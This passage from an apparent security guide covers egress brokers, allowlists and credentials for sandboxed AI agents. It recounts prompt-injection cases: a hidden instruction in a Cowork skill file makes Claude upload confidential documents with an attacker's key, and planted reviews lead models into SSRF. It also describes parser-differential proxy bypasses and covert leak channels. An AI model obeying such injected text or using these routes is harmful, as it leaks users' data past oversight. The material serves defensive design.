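| Azure AKS | A paid add-on | Performance may fall above about 1,000 requests per second per pod (a unit of one or more containers) |
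| Google GKE | Built in, with a particular network setup | At most 50 resolved addresses for each name |

All three also offer private connections to their model services. The rule can then use a private address instead of a public one, which should avoid most of the trouble with shared and changing addresses.

The paper shows how these parts could fit together but does not test how well they work. Podala Narasimha reports no attack success rates, delays or costs, and no red-team exercise on the sample policies. The paper's table of which layers stop which attacks records the author's own assessment. It would be especially useful to run one of the paper's proposed experiments, which disables the layers above each control to check whether that control alone prevents the harm.

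### When the check and the connection disagree

The empty-allowlist bug turned off Claude Code's network restriction. A second flaw let code in the sandbox reach a forbidden host even though the restriction was on and connections still went through the proxy.

The proxy checked the requested hostname against the policy, and the operating system then used that hostname to connect. SecurityWeek reports that an attacker could supply a malformed hostname that the proxy treated as a subdomain of a permitted site but the operating system treated as the attacker's host. This is a parser differential, a fault in which two programs interpret the same input differently and one makes a security decision for the other.

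The flaw was present for more than five months from 20 October 2025, when the sandbox became generally available. Guan, who reported this flaw too, says that it lasted until version 2.1.90 in April 2026, but Anthropic told SecurityWeek that it published the fix to the sandbox library on 27 March and shipped it in version 2.1.88 on 31 March, three days before Guan's report. Anthropic's account is more detailed and is probably right about the first fixed version, but both accounts treat 2.1.90 as fixed, so an administrator can require that version or later. Guan complains that Anthropic neither assigned the flaw a CVE identifier nor mentioned it in the release notes.

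For complete mediation, the broker must check every request, and its decision must apply to the destination that the connection actually uses. A broker should reject malformed hostnames, convert the rest to one standard form, and use that form for the policy check, the lookup and the connection. Pinning might not have helped here, because the lookup itself could have used the wrong reading of the name.

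Domain fronting creates a similar mismatch inside an encrypted connection. A program gives the proxy the name of a permitted site, then requests a different site in the encrypted traffic. This can work when one hosting company serves both. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's proxy may be open to it, because the proxy relies on the name the program supplies and doesn't inspect the encrypted traffic by default. A proxy that does inspect it can compare the two names.

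In February 2026, GitLab (2026) recorded a simpler name-matching flaw in Claude Code's separate web-fetch tool. The tool checked only whether an address started with a trusted domain. The end of a domain name determines who owns it, so an attacker could pass the check by registering a domain that began with the trusted name.

#### Standard isolation and custom proxies

These cases fit Anthropic's finding that its own allowlist proxy failed while standard isolation software held. However, Anthropic was writing about a different incident, in which Cowork uploaded files to an attacker's account through Anthropic's API. The proxy had correctly identified a permitted host, but the policy was too broad. The hostname flaw was a coding error that a narrower policy might not have prevented.

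Relying on established software is sound for isolation and partly workable for the broker. INNOQ uses Squid, a widely used proxy, with a short list of permitted sites. simedw uses mitmproxy, which is also established, but adds custom Python code to check each run's permissions and supply credentials, and the operator is still responsible for any mistakes in that code.

The proxy also has a harder task than the isolation software because it has to interpret whatever the agent's code sends, including hostnames, which a hypervisor doesn't need to interpret. Even a mature proxy will probably have more policy mistakes than a hypervisor, which is a reason to keep the broker small, as Anderson required. The firewall rule beneath it can be even smaller, because it contains only one address and port. But that rule couldn't have stopped the hostname flaw, since the proxy itself made the forbidden connection.

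### Negative tests for the coding agent

A negative test attempts something that the boundary should block. The tester needs a server and a domain outside the company's network to see what arrives. An error inside the sandbox doesn't prove that no data got out, because a DNS lookup may have carried some out before the connection failed.

The tests have to run where the agent's code runs. In Claude Code, commands that a user types at the shell prompt usually run outside the sandbox, so Anthropic tells users to ask Claude to run the test commands. The `codex sandbox` command runs a program under Codex's restrictions. The tester should first confirm that a download from the package registry works through the broker, because a broken network would also pass nearly every test.

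| Test from inside the sandbox | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Unset the proxy variables and contact the tester's server, then the package registry | Both connections fail, because neither goes through the broker |
| Request the tester's server through the broker | The broker refuses and logs the request |
| Contact the tester's server by IPv4 and IPv6 address, directly and through the broker | Nothing arrives |
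| Send UDP and ICMP traffic to the tester's server | Nothing arrives |
| Look up a new name under the tester's domain | The domain's name server receives no query |
| Contact the host, a neighbouring container, an internal system and the broker's other ports | Every connection fails |
| Contact the cloud metadata service, directly and through a temporarily permitted name that resolves to it | Both attempts fail |
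| Send the broker malformed hostnames and names that resemble permitted ones | The broker refuses them before any lookup |
| Empty the allowlist and try the package registry | The broker refuses the request |
| Stop the broker | The agent has no outside access |
| Try to edit the firewall rules, the broker's policy and the agent's protected settings | The operating system denies every change |
| Restart the machine and repeat the connection tests | The results are the same |
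| Repeat the connection tests from the local database tool server and from any container the agent can start | Nothing reaches the tester's server |

The tool-server test is likely to fail with Claude Code's built-in sandbox, which doesn't cover local tool servers. If it does fail, the company also needs a boundary around the server, even when every test from the agent's shell passed.

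## What an allowlist entry permits

A broker can pass every negative test and still forward stolen data, because those tests cover only what the policy forbids. An administrator also has to know how much each allowlist entry lets through. An entry such as `tracker.example` has two possible readings.

An allowlist entry can mean that the agent may use every function reachable at that host, under any account whose credentials the agent's code can obtain. The more natural reading is that the entry marks a safe destination, which the agent may connect to if the company that runs the host is trustworthy. Anthropic held this narrower view of its own allowlist until an attack on Claude Cowork, and now thinks of an entry as a "capability grant".

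An allowlist entry for an issue tracker can permit more than the company intends, even if the tracker's operator is honest. The company wants the agent to read and update bug reports, but an entry that contains only the hostname also lets it upload attachments, open a public project and perhaps set up a webhook, an address to which the tracker sends copies of new issues. If a planted instruction includes the key to an attacker's own account on the tracker, the agent can do these things in that account too.

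### How files left Claude Cowork

Cowork ran the agent's code in a virtual machine, and its broker refused connections to nearly every domain. Anthropic's API was on the allowlist because the product can't work without it. That API also stores uploaded files, and the key in each request determines whose account receives them.

PromptArmor, a company that assesses AI products for security, described an attack on this arrangement in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, two days after Cowork's release as a research preview. Willison (2026) linked to it on 14 January in a post with the same title. In the demonstration, a user gave Cowork a folder of confidential property documents and uploaded a file that looked like a "skill", a set of reusable instructions for Claude. Hidden text in the file contained the attacker's API key and instructions to use it to upload the largest document Claude could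 find.

Claude sent the request without needing anyone's approval, and the proxy forwarded it because the hostname was permitted. The attacker's account then held a loan estimate with financial figures and partial social security numbers, and the attacker could ask Claude questions about it.

PromptArmor ran this demonstration on Claude Haiku, a small model. In a second test, Claude Opus 4.5, which resisted injections better, leaked customer records by the same route. In both tests, the boundary did not stop the attack once the model followed the injected instructions. PromptArmor gives no success rate for either model, so the tests don't show how often the attack would work.

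Before Cowork existed, security researcher Johann Rehberger had found the same flaw in the code-execution feature of Anthropic's chat product, as Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* recounts. The feature's default network setting was called "Package managers only", but the first entry on its list of approved domains was Anthropic's API. An attacker could steal data through repeated uploads of up to 30 MB per file.

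Rehberger reported this flaw on 25 October 2025. Anthropic closed the report within an hour as a model safety issue outside the scope of its programme, then said on 30 October that such flaws were in scope and that it had closed the report by mistake. According to PromptArmor, the flaw was still not fixed when Cowork launched. The mistake is easier to understand if one assumes that an allowlist entry only marks a destination as safe, since on that assumption the broker worked correctly and only the model failed.

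Rehberger proposed that the sandbox should be able to communicate only with the logged-in user's account. Anthropic eventually did something close to this. A proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine now decrypts requests to the API and forwards only those with the session's own token, so requests with an attacker's key don't reach the API. The proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch an address for the sender.

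Anthropic put the proxy in the virtual machine because its API servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from other customers' requests. That explains why the check isn't on the servers, but a proxy on the user's computer, outside the virtual machine, could also identify where a connection came from and would probably be harder to tamper with if the agent's code gained root access.

### The broker's decision, step by step

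Cowork's original proxy approved any request whose hostname matched an allowlist entry. A fuller procedure has eight steps, some of which require the broker to decrypt the traffic.

| Step | What the broker does | Needs decryption? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the workload | Establishes which sandbox, and ideally which program, opened the connection | No |
| 2. Normalize the destination | Puts the hostname, port and path into one standard form and rejects malformed ones | For the path |
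| 3. Resolve and check the address | Looks up a listed name, refuses forbidden addresses and pins the one it accepts | No |
| 4. Match host, method and path | Compares the request with the entries for this workload | For the method and path |
| 5. Check the account or tenant | Confirms that the request uses an account meant for this session | Usually |
| 6. Inspect the content | Searches the headers and body for secrets and other forbidden data | Yes |
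| 7. Forward or refuse | Connects to the checked address, or refuses if any step failed or couldn't finish | No |
| 8. Log | Records the workload, destination, matching entry and decision | For the details of the request |

The lookup in step 3 must happen only for names on the allowlist, because looking up an attacker's name can itself carry data out.

Identifying the program is useful because different programs need different hosts. NVIDIA's OpenShell, a sandbox system for agents, does this on Linux by querying the operating system for the executable that opened the connection. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, OpenShell also records a hash (a digital fingerprint) of each executable when it first runs and refuses connections if the file later changes. These checks help less with an interpreter such as Node.js, because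 it runs whatever script the agent has just written, and the executable is the same whether that script is harmless or malicious.

Paths need the same care as hostnames. A slash separates the parts of a path, but a client can also encode it as `%2F`. If the broker and the server interpret that differently, the broker may approve the wrong path. OpenShell rejects encoded slashes by default. The npm registry uses them in some package names, so a setting described in NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* permits them for one host at a time.

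Shared services identify the tenant (the customer whose part of the service a request will reach) in different places. Some cloud services use the hostname, which a relaying broker can read. Code-hosting sites usually put the owner's name in the path. With Anthropic's API, only the key identified the account, so the broker had to read the request's headers.

### What decryption costs

Inspection works only if the agent's programs trust the broker's certificates. OpenShell sets six environment variables to arrange this, because curl, Git, Node.js, Deno and Python's libraries find their trusted certificates in different ways. A program that accepts only one particular certificate will still fail to connect. Decryption also fails when the server requires a client certificate, because the broker doesn't have the client's private key. OpenShell's `tls: skip` setting turns off decryption for such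 hosts, which also disables every check on individual requests.

Compatibility problems can prevent inspection of traffic to a host that needs it. NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs* covers a companion product that supplies OpenShell with ready-made policies. The product's preset for npm leaves traffic encrypted because a networking library in Node.js 22 doesn't work with the inspected connection. OpenShell still checks the host, port and program, but can't distinguish a download from an upload. Anyone with a free account can publish a package on npm, so an upload could make stolen data public. The preset for Python's package index allows inspection and permits only GET and HEAD requests, which blocks publishing.

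Whoever uses the agent loses some privacy, because the broker's operator can read prompts, source code and personal logins that encryption would have hidden. A company can limit this by inspecting only the sandbox's traffic, not the employee's own browsing, and by keeping request bodies out of the logs.

The key that signs the broker's certificates is also a security risk, because anyone who steals it can impersonate any website to the programs that trust it. OpenShell creates a temporary signing key for each sandbox, so a stolen one should be useless elsewhere. The broker is also the only program that checks the real server's certificate. If that check is flawed, the agent's software can't detect an impostor.

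Encrypted hostnames make the choice between relaying and inspecting matter more, because a relaying proxy can't check the encrypted name against the one in the CONNECT request. An inspecting proxy can't read the encrypted name either, because it lacks the real server's key. But it answers the handshake in the server's place, so the connection fails unless the program retries without encrypting the name. If the program does retry that way, the proxy can decrypt the request and check it for domain fronting.

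Decrypting traffic is worthwhile mainly for hosts where outsiders can have accounts or receive data. For a server that only the company controls and that stores nothing for outsiders, checking the host and program may be enough.

### Requests that lead somewhere else

A broker can usually reach more than the sandbox can, often including the company's internal network. If an attacker plants instructions that make the agent request an internal address, and the broker carries out the request, the attacker has reached a system that was closed to outsiders. This is server-side request forgery (SSRF), which affected web applications long before agents existed.

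*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes attacks on a concert-ticket chatbot that the researchers built. The model's only tool fetched any address the model supplied. An administrative service on the same machine accepted only local connections, so the tool could reach it but outsiders couldn't. In April 2026 the researchers ran four kinds of direct attack ten times each on every one of seven models. Llama 3.3 70B made the forbidden request in all 40 trials, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 never did.

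The researchers then added an allowlist to the model's instructions, which stopped every direct attack. They also planted a customer review claiming that the list had been extended to include the administrative service. The attack through the review succeeded against Llama in 10 of 10 trials, compared with 6 of 10 when the instructions contained no list. The same change reduced successful attacks on GPT-oss 120B from 5 to none. Each set of ten trials took place in a single conversation, so the trials weren't independent, and Llama's increase from 6 to 10 may not mean much. The 10 successes still show that a list in the prompt is only more text for the model to process. A broker that refuses local addresses would have blocked all 10 attacks.

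NVIDIA's OpenShell refuses addresses on the local machine and in the range that contains the cloud metadata service, even if the policy permits them. It allows private addresses if the administrator has listed the exact hostname, but not if the name matched only a wildcard. This seems a sensible compromise, because an administrator who types `tracker.internal.example` presumably means to permit an internal system. Where the task allows it, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend a stricter design in which the model supplies only an event identifier and the application builds the address.

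A permitted server can also answer with a redirect to another address. If the agent's program follows the redirect, the broker checks the new request. But if the broker follows the redirect itself after checking only the first address, it could connect to an address that isn't allowed. It should either run all the checks again or pass the redirect back to the program. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian advise rejecting redirects, which is safer but will break downloads from any site that redirects to a separate file server.

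Some permitted services fetch URLs for their customers. The service makes that connection from its own machines, so the traffic does not pass through the broker. Anthropic's block on certain headers closed one such route. NVIDIA's NemoClaw preset for Tavily, a search service, leaves a similar route open by permitting requests for Tavily to extract a page's text. An agent could put data into the URL of an attacker's page, and Tavily might send that data to the attacker when it fetches the page. A broker can prevent this only by examining the URL inside the request to Tavily.

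### Wildcards, shared hosting and uploads

PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) warns against wildcards such as `*.amazonaws.com`. A developer may add this one to reach a single storage bucket, but any AWS customer, including an attacker, can create a name that matches it. OpenShell rejects the broadest wildcards, such as `*.com`, but it has no similar way to catch `*.amazonaws.com`, which has the same form as the harmless `*.example.com`. The administrator has to find out who can register names under each domain to tell them apart.

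Allowing only an exact hostname doesn't help if all of a service's customers share it. An agent with access to `github.com` can put data in a public repository and read further instructions an attacker posted there. Restricting the agent to GET requests may not help either. On `docs.google.com`, where many companies keep their documents, an attacker can create a form that accepts answers in the URL of a GET request. A path rule that permits only the company's own documents would block the form.

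PromptArmor suggests asking three questions before adding a domain: whether outsiders can create their own addresses under it, whether it accepts uploads with a key an attacker could supply, and whether outsiders can receive submissions there. For popular services, at least one answer is often yes. An allowlist can still include such a service, but the entry needs to specify a path or account as well as a host.

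### Rules in OpenShell, NemoClaw and Pipelock

Some products allow much narrower entries than others. GitHub lets administrators control Copilot agents' access by domain and URL. OpenShell and NemoClaw offer finer rules, while Pipelock, an open-source broker by Joshua Waldrep, relies more on scanning. Nearly everything in the comparison below is a developer's claim about its own product. The Pipelock column comes from the project's description of version 3.7.0, as reproduced by Glama, a directory of tool servers.

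| | OpenShell | NemoClaw | Pipelock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlisted host | Refused | Refused, unless a preset or an approval adds it | Refused in strict mode; the default mode permits browsing and scans it |
| Rules for a request | Program, method, path, query, and the operation in GraphQL (a query language for web services) | The same system, with 16 ready-made presets | Domain lists, plus checks on the length and content of addresses |
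| Content | Reads GraphQL operations, but doesn't search for secrets | The same | Searches for 65 kinds of credential and for text that looks random |
| Volume | No limit among the policy fields | The same | Limits on requests and data for each domain |

OpenShell can restrict individual requests, but by default it restricts only which connections a program can open. If an entry has no `protocol` field, the proxy checks only the host, port and program. If the entry has that field but doesn't set `enforcement`, OpenShell logs forbidden requests but still forwards them. NVIDIA recommends this audit mode for trying out rules before enforcing them.

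The default is easy to overlook. NVIDIA's schema reference ends with an example meant to give read-only access to npm, but its npm entry has no `enforcement` line. Under the documented default, OpenShell would log an attempt to publish a package and let it through.

Path patterns are another source of mistakes. In NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies*, `*` matches exactly one path segment, the text between two slashes. GitHub's API uses two segments for a repository's owner and name, as in `/repos/acme/shop/rulesets`. The schema reference has sample rules to stop an agent from reviewing code changes or altering a branch's protection, but they have only one `*` where GitHub has two segments. By NVIDIA's definition, these rules would miss the real requests. Because they are deny rules that make exceptions to broader access, the missed requests would be allowed without any visible failure.

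The access an entry grants can also last longer than intended. When an operator approves a blocked host in OpenShell, the approval stays in force until someone destroys the sandbox. Removing an entry doesn't cut off a raw stream that is already open, such as a WebSocket connection.

Pipelock's strict mode closes the channels to unlisted hosts by permitting only listed API domains. The Cowork attack used a domain of the kind that strict mode permits, so Pipelock's description is too strong in claiming that "there is no exfiltration channel through the proxy itself" in this mode.

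Pipelock's scanner could catch some leaks to allowlisted hosts. Without TLS interception, it can read little more than the hostname of an encrypted request. It looks for secrets before the DNS lookup, which prevents a leak through the lookup itself. Help Net Security's *Pipelock*, about an earlier version, reports that the scanner blocks requests it can't finish checking, such as those with oversized bodies. But a scanner can only recognise patterns. According to Pipelock's own table of attacks, the default mode logs an encrypted secret in an address without blocking the request, and it does so only if the text looks random enough.

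### A policy for the coding agent

The coding agent needs the model's API, the package registry and the remote tool server for the issue tracker. The local tool server for the customer database needs no outside access, so it has no entry. A policy in OpenShell's general style could look like this:

```yaml
network_policies:
  model_api:
    endpoints:
      - host: api.model.example
        port: 443
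        protocol: rest
        enforcement: enforce
        account: this-session
        rules:
          - allow: { method: POST, path: /v1/messages }
    binaries:
      - path: /usr/local/bin/agent

  package_registry:
    endpoints:
      - host: packages.example
        port: 443
        protocol: rest
        enforcement: enforce
        account: none
        rules:
          - allow: { method: GET, path_list: approved-files.txt }
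    binaries:
      - path: /usr/local/bin/installer

  issue_tracker:
    endpoints:
      - host: tracker.example
        port: 443
        protocol: rest
        enforcement: enforce
        account: this-session
        rules:
          - allow: { method: POST, path: /mcp }
    binaries:
      - path: /usr/local/bin/agent
```

The `account` and `path_list` fields are invented. The `account` field limits which credentials a request may carry, and `path_list` permits only the exact package files it lists, with nothing added to the address.

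First, the installer downloads an approved library. The broker recognises the program, finds the host on its list and checks that the address is public. The method and path match, the request carries no credentials, and the content check finds nothing. The broker forwards the request and logs it.

Next, planted instructions make the agent write a Python script that uploads a file to the model's API with an attacker's key, as in the Cowork attack. The broker blocks the request because Python isn't among the programs listed for that host. If the attacker got the agent program itself to send the request, the broker would still block it, because the policy permits `/v1/messages` but not the upload path. If the company later needed uploads and added that path, only the account rule would stop the attack, because the key belongs to someone else.

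If an agent posts customer records as a comment on a public issue, the program, host, method and path all match the allowlist entry, and the request uses the company's own account. A content check might recognise a credit card number, but names and complaints in ordinary sentences look much like any other comment, so the broker forwards the request.

Restricting an allowlist entry to a narrower path can't separate reading an issue from commenting on one, because both are POST requests to `/mcp`. Only a gateway that inspects the tool call can treat them differently.

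### How much permitted requests can leak

Even the first request, the harmless download, can carry a little information. Suppose the list of approved files has 1,000 entries and an attacker can see which ones the agent downloads, perhaps by breaking into the registry. The agent's code can then send the attacker data through its choice of downloads, with each file standing for one of 1,000 symbols.

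With *k* permitted forms of request, a series of *n* requests can take k^n different forms. It therefore carries at most n log₂ k bits to someone who can observe it. A 256-bit encryption key has 2^256 possible values, so the number of requests needed to send one is:

```text
1000^n >= 2^256
n >= 256 / log2(1000) = 256 / 9.97 = 25.7
```

Twenty-six downloads are enough, and installing a medium-sized project can easily take more than that.

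The result depends on *k* being small, which is why the example policy lists exact files. If the policy permitted any path on the registry, the agent could put 43 characters from a 64-character alphabet into one address and send the whole key in a single request. Any request with a free-form body could also carry the whole key.

A rate limit fixes how quickly the requests can go out. Here is its effect on the 256-bit key and on a 30 MB file, the largest that Rehberger's attack could take in one upload:

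| Limit on downloads from 1,000 files | 256-bit key | 30 MB file |
|---|---|---|
| 60 a minute | 26 seconds | About 9 months |
| 1 a minute | 26 minutes | About 46 years |
| 20 in total | At most 199 bits get out | At most 25 bytes get out |

A narrow policy with a rate limit makes stealing documents impractical but hardly protects a key. Even the limit of 20 downloads leaves only about 57 bits to guess, and a well-funded attacker could try every possibility. The limit also has to apply for as long as the secret is valid, because if it resets with each new task, the agent can send the rest of the key in the next one.

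Data budgets count bytes, so they are most useful for requests with free-form bodies. A budget of 10,000 bytes would stop the upload of a large document but would still allow 312 keys of 32 bytes each. If each domain has its own limit, as in Pipelock, an agent that can reach ten domains gets ten budgets, although the attacker needs a way to observe the requests to each domain.

The formula leaves out several things, and most of them help the attacker:

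- Timing can carry information as well. If the agent makes one download a minute and the attacker can tell in which second it happened, each request carries almost 16 bits instead of 10, and the key needs only 17 requests.
- The choice of whether to send a request at all is a signal. A policy with a single permitted form gives *k* = 1 and a bound of zero, but the agent can still communicate by sending more or fewer requests.
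- Every visible difference counts as a separate form, including optional headers and their order. A broker can remove many of these differences by rewriting each request in a standard form.
- The attacker may see less than the formula assumes. Someone who sees only the total downloads of each file doesn't learn their order, and would need 44 requests for the key. Other people's downloads would blur the totals further.

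The number of bits leaked doesn't measure the harm. Whether a particular person is in the customer database is a single bit, and one download can reveal it. No practical rate limit prevents a leak that small, so such information has to stay out of the sandbox whenever the task doesn't need it.

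## Credentials, delegated authority and the confused deputy

An agent can send a 256-bit key out of the sandbox through 26 permitted downloads, so an operator can't rely on the egress broker to prevent leaks. It is safer if the agent never has the key. But the coding agent still needs the issue tracker, which accepts only requests that include a credential, such as an API key or an access token. A common solution is credential injection, in which the broker holds the credential and adds it to the agent's requests. The tracker is then a brokered resource, which the agent can use only through the broker.

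An operator might want three things from this arrangement:

- The agent cannot read the credential.
- Nobody can use the credential outside the purpose it was issued for.
- The agent cannot cause the broker to misuse the credential.

Credential injection secures only the first of these.

### What injection leaves open

Suppose the company's tracker token can edit every project. When the broker injects the token, planted instructions can't make the agent reveal it, because the token isn't in the sandbox. They can still make the agent send a request to delete a project. If the policy permits that path, the broker adds the token, and the tracker receives a valid request from the company.

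A narrower token would prevent the deletion. If the token permits only reading and commenting on issues in one project, the tracker rejects any delete request the broker forwards. An attacker who broke into the broker would also gain less access. But the agent could still post customer records in a comment, because the token allows comments.

Infosecurity Magazine's *What Amazon's Blocking of Meta’s AI Shopping Agent Reveals* reports that Amazon recently blocked Meta's agent Muse from making purchases, partly because Muse appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta replied that the credentials go into secure storage that the model never reads. Even if that is true, it doesn't address Amazon's other complaints, that Meta never requested access and that Muse doesn't identify itself as an agent.

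The broker can also leak a credential by injecting it carelessly. It should add the credential only after checking the destination, and should remove it if a redirect leads to another host. Some web services have debugging pages that return a request's headers to the sender, which would give the credential to the agent. The broker can block these pages or remove the credential from replies.

### Hardy's compiler

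A confused deputy is a program that has legitimate authority and is led to use it for someone who lacks it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) illustrates the problem with a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

Tymshare's users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so it had permission to write to any file there, including the billing file. A user learned the billing file's name and gave it to the compiler as the output file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing file.

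Hardy explains that the compiler "runs with authority stemming from two sources", its user's permissions and its own. It had no way to specify which of the two it was using for a particular file. Checking for the billing file's name wouldn't have solved this, because the directory held other sensitive files and some users might legitimately write to that directory. Tymshare added a way for programs to switch between the two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

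Hardy's solution was capabilities. A capability both identifies a file and authorizes its holder to use it. The user would have given the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A user with no capability for the billing file couldn't have passed one to the compiler.

In the coding-agent example, the outsider who files the issue corresponds to Hardy's user, the agent to the compiler and the customer database to the billing file. The outsider can't query the database, but the agent can. The broker is a second deputy because it uses the tracker's token on the agent's behalf and has no information about whose words led to the request.

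The compiler was easier to fix than an agent because its programmers knew which file was for statistics and which was for the user, so they could write code that used the right capability for each. A model can't reliably separate its user's instructions from an outsider's, so it may choose the wrong capability.

Capabilities still help if ordinary software grants them. When a developer assigns issue 412 to the agent, the company's software could give the agent permission, for that task only, to read the issue, comment on it and look up the one customer who reported the bug. The agent then couldn't fetch other customers' records, even if the model followed an instruction to do so. It could still be instructed to post that customer's record in a comment, because the task requires permission both to look up the customer and to comment.

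*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk) formally defines freedom from confused deputy attacks and relates it to information-flow integrity, which concerns the influence of untrusted data on trusted operations. This connection helps explain why permission checks are not enough to prevent these attacks, since the checks consider what a request does, but the attacks depend on who influenced it.

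### From issue to revocation

A brokered credential should begin as an access token for one task, not as an employee's password or a permanent key. An authorization server, the service that grants access, issues the token with an audience (the service that should accept it) and scopes (named permissions such as `issues:read`).

Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP) authorization specification, clients should request only the scopes they need. If a later call needs more, the tool server should refuse it and list the missing scopes. The client should then request a new token that combines those scopes with the ones it requested earlier, so that a long task doesn't lose permissions it still needs. This process is called step-up authorization.

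With step-up authorization, a task's permissions tend to grow and never shrink. An agent under an attacker's influence can also trigger a step-up request by attempting a call it isn't permitted to make. The broker should therefore check each request against policy before asking anyone to approve it, and the next task should start with a new, narrow token.

The broker keeps the token outside the sandbox and attaches it at the boundary. It does the same with any refresh token, a longer-lived credential it can exchange for new access tokens. MCP requires clients to send access tokens in a header and forbids putting them in a URL's query string. URLs often end up in logs, where other people could find the token.

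Expiry limits how long a stolen copy of a token works. A one-hour token stolen at a random point in its life works for another 30 minutes on average. But expiry doesn't stop an agent that misuses the token through the broker, because the broker will keep renewing it. The broker needs to stop renewing the token when the task ends.

Revocation cancels a token before it expires, though not always at once. Some services check only a token's signature and expiry time, not whether the authorization server has revoked it, so a revoked token keeps working there until it expires. A broker can cut off the agent's access sooner by no longer attaching the token to its requests. The agent has no copy, so its next request fails. This is a practical advantage of injection besides secrecy.

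#### Cowork and Codex cloud

Claude Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the host computer's keychain, the operating system's store for passwords and keys, and gives the virtual machine a session token instead. Codex cloud gives the setup scripts its secrets and removes them before the agent starts.

| Arrangement | Can the agent read the credential? | What could a thief do with it? | Can the agent cause its misuse? |
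|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent key in the sandbox | Yes | Anything the key permits, until someone revokes it | Yes |
| Codex cloud secret | Not after setup, unless a script saved a copy | Nothing, if no copy remains to steal | No, because nothing uses it after setup |
| Cowork session token | Possibly, if its code controls the virtual machine | At most, what that session may do | Yes, within the session's permissions |
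| Broad token held by a broker | No | Anything it permits, after breaking into the broker | Yes, in any request the policy allows |
| Narrow token held by a broker | No | Only what the task needed, until it expires | Yes, within the task's permissions |

Codex cloud gives the best protection for a secret that only setup needs, such as the password to a private package registry. After setup, no deputy holds the password, so the agent can't cause a deputy to misuse it. A malicious package can still steal the password during installation, though, and a setup script might leave a copy in a configuration file. Developers also lose the protection if they put the password in an ordinary environment variable, which stays available while the agent runs.

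Removing secrets doesn't work for the tracker token, which the coding agent needs throughout its task. Cowork likewise needs continued access to its model. A session token is a reasonable compromise because it keeps the user's main credentials out of the virtual machine. It also lets the proxy reject requests made with an attacker's key, such as those in the file-upload attack.

### How an MCP client obtains a token

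MCP's authorization rules are a version of OAuth, a standard that lets users give a program access to a service without sharing their password with it. The rules apply to tool servers reached over HTTP. Local servers that communicate through standard input and output should take their credentials from the environment instead, so the rules don't protect the password that the coding agent's local server uses for the customer database.

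When the coding agent's client first connects to the remote issue tracker, it goes through these steps:

1. The client calls the tool server without a token. The server refuses and gives the address of a metadata file that lists its authorization servers. The client chooses one and fetches that server's own metadata.
2. The client identifies itself to the authorization server. The preferred method is to use a web address as the client's ID, with a file at that address giving details of the client.
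3. The client opens the user's browser at the authorization server. Its request names the tool server and the scopes it wants. The user approves.
4. The authorization server sends a one-time code back through the browser. The client exchanges the code for an access token and names the tool server again. It must also supply a secret that matches a value it sent in step 3, so a thief who intercepts the code can't use it.
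5. The client sends the token with every request. The tool server checks that the token is valid and that the authorization server issued it for this tool server. If either check fails, it refuses the request.

The contents of a token for the tracker might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example",
  "sub": "employee-83",
  "aud": "https://tracker.example/mcp",
  "scope": "issues:read issues:comment",
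  "exp": 1791374400
}
```

The fields give the issuer, the user, the audience, the scopes and the expiry time. If the agent's client sent this token to a malicious tool server, that server could use it at the tracker, but not at other services that check the audience. To prevent misuse at the tracker, the specification also forbids clients from sending a server any token that the server's own authorization server didn't issue.

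The audience check also depends on the authorization server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) notes that the request in steps 3 and 4 binds the token to a tool server only if the authorization server supports audience binding. A company can test the check by sending its tool server a valid token issued for a different service, which the server should refuse.

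#### Two risks in the exchange

During discovery, the client fetches addresses supplied by the tool server. A malicious server could supply the address of an internal system or the cloud metadata service, another form of server-side request forgery. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends that operators who run clients on servers consider an egress proxy that blocks internal destinations. For the coding agent, the allowlist would have to include both the tracker and its authorization server.

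The other risk comes from one client often dealing with many authorization servers. In a mix-up attack, an attacker who controls one server tricks the client into sending that server a code issued by an honest one. The July 2026 revision is meant to prevent this by requiring the client to record the issuer it expects before opening the browser. If the reply includes an issuer, the client must check that it exactly matches the recorded one before redeeming the code.

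An authorization server may still omit the issuer, and the client proceeds unless the server's metadata indicates that the issuer will be included. According to the Model Context Protocol specification, a later version is expected to close this gap. The July revision also prohibits a client from reusing its own credentials with a different authorization server.

Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* points out that none of these ideas is new to OAuth. That is reassuring about the design, but servers don't necessarily follow it. Authorization is optional in MCP, and *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) warns that older servers may not have kept up. Zhou and colleagues, cited in *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026), measured 7,973 live remote servers and found that more than 40% offered tools without authentication.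 They also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in each.

### Why a server must not pass a token on

Many tool servers are a thin layer over another service. The tracker's tool server, for example, may call the tracker's ordinary API. MCP forbids the tool server from forwarding the token that the client sent, although that would be the easiest way to make the call. The tool server has to obtain a separate token from the API's authorization server.

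If the API accepted the forwarded token, the token's audience would no longer limit where it works. An attacker who broke into one service could use the tokens that service received at all the others. A client could also send its token straight to the API, avoiding the tool server's rate limits and checks. Model Context Protocol adds that forwarding confuses the logs, because the API may record a request under an identity other than the sending server's.

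One advantage of forwarding the user's token is that the API can see which user is behind a request. A developer who replaces that token with a single powerful account for all users loses this information. The tool server also becomes a more dangerous deputy, because one user might induce it to fetch another's data. OAuth Token Exchange, a 2020 standard, avoids this by issuing a new token that records which user the server is acting for.

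The same rule applies to a tool gateway, which is a server to the agent and a client to the tool servers. It needs a token for each tool server, separate from the one the agent's client uses to reach the gateway.

#### Consent given to a shared proxy

Separate tokens don't prevent every confused deputy problem. For example, a proxy might connect many AI applications to a calendar service, using the same client ID for all of them. When a user connects a legitimate application, the calendar service prompts the user to approve the proxy and stores a cookie in the browser to skip the prompt next time.

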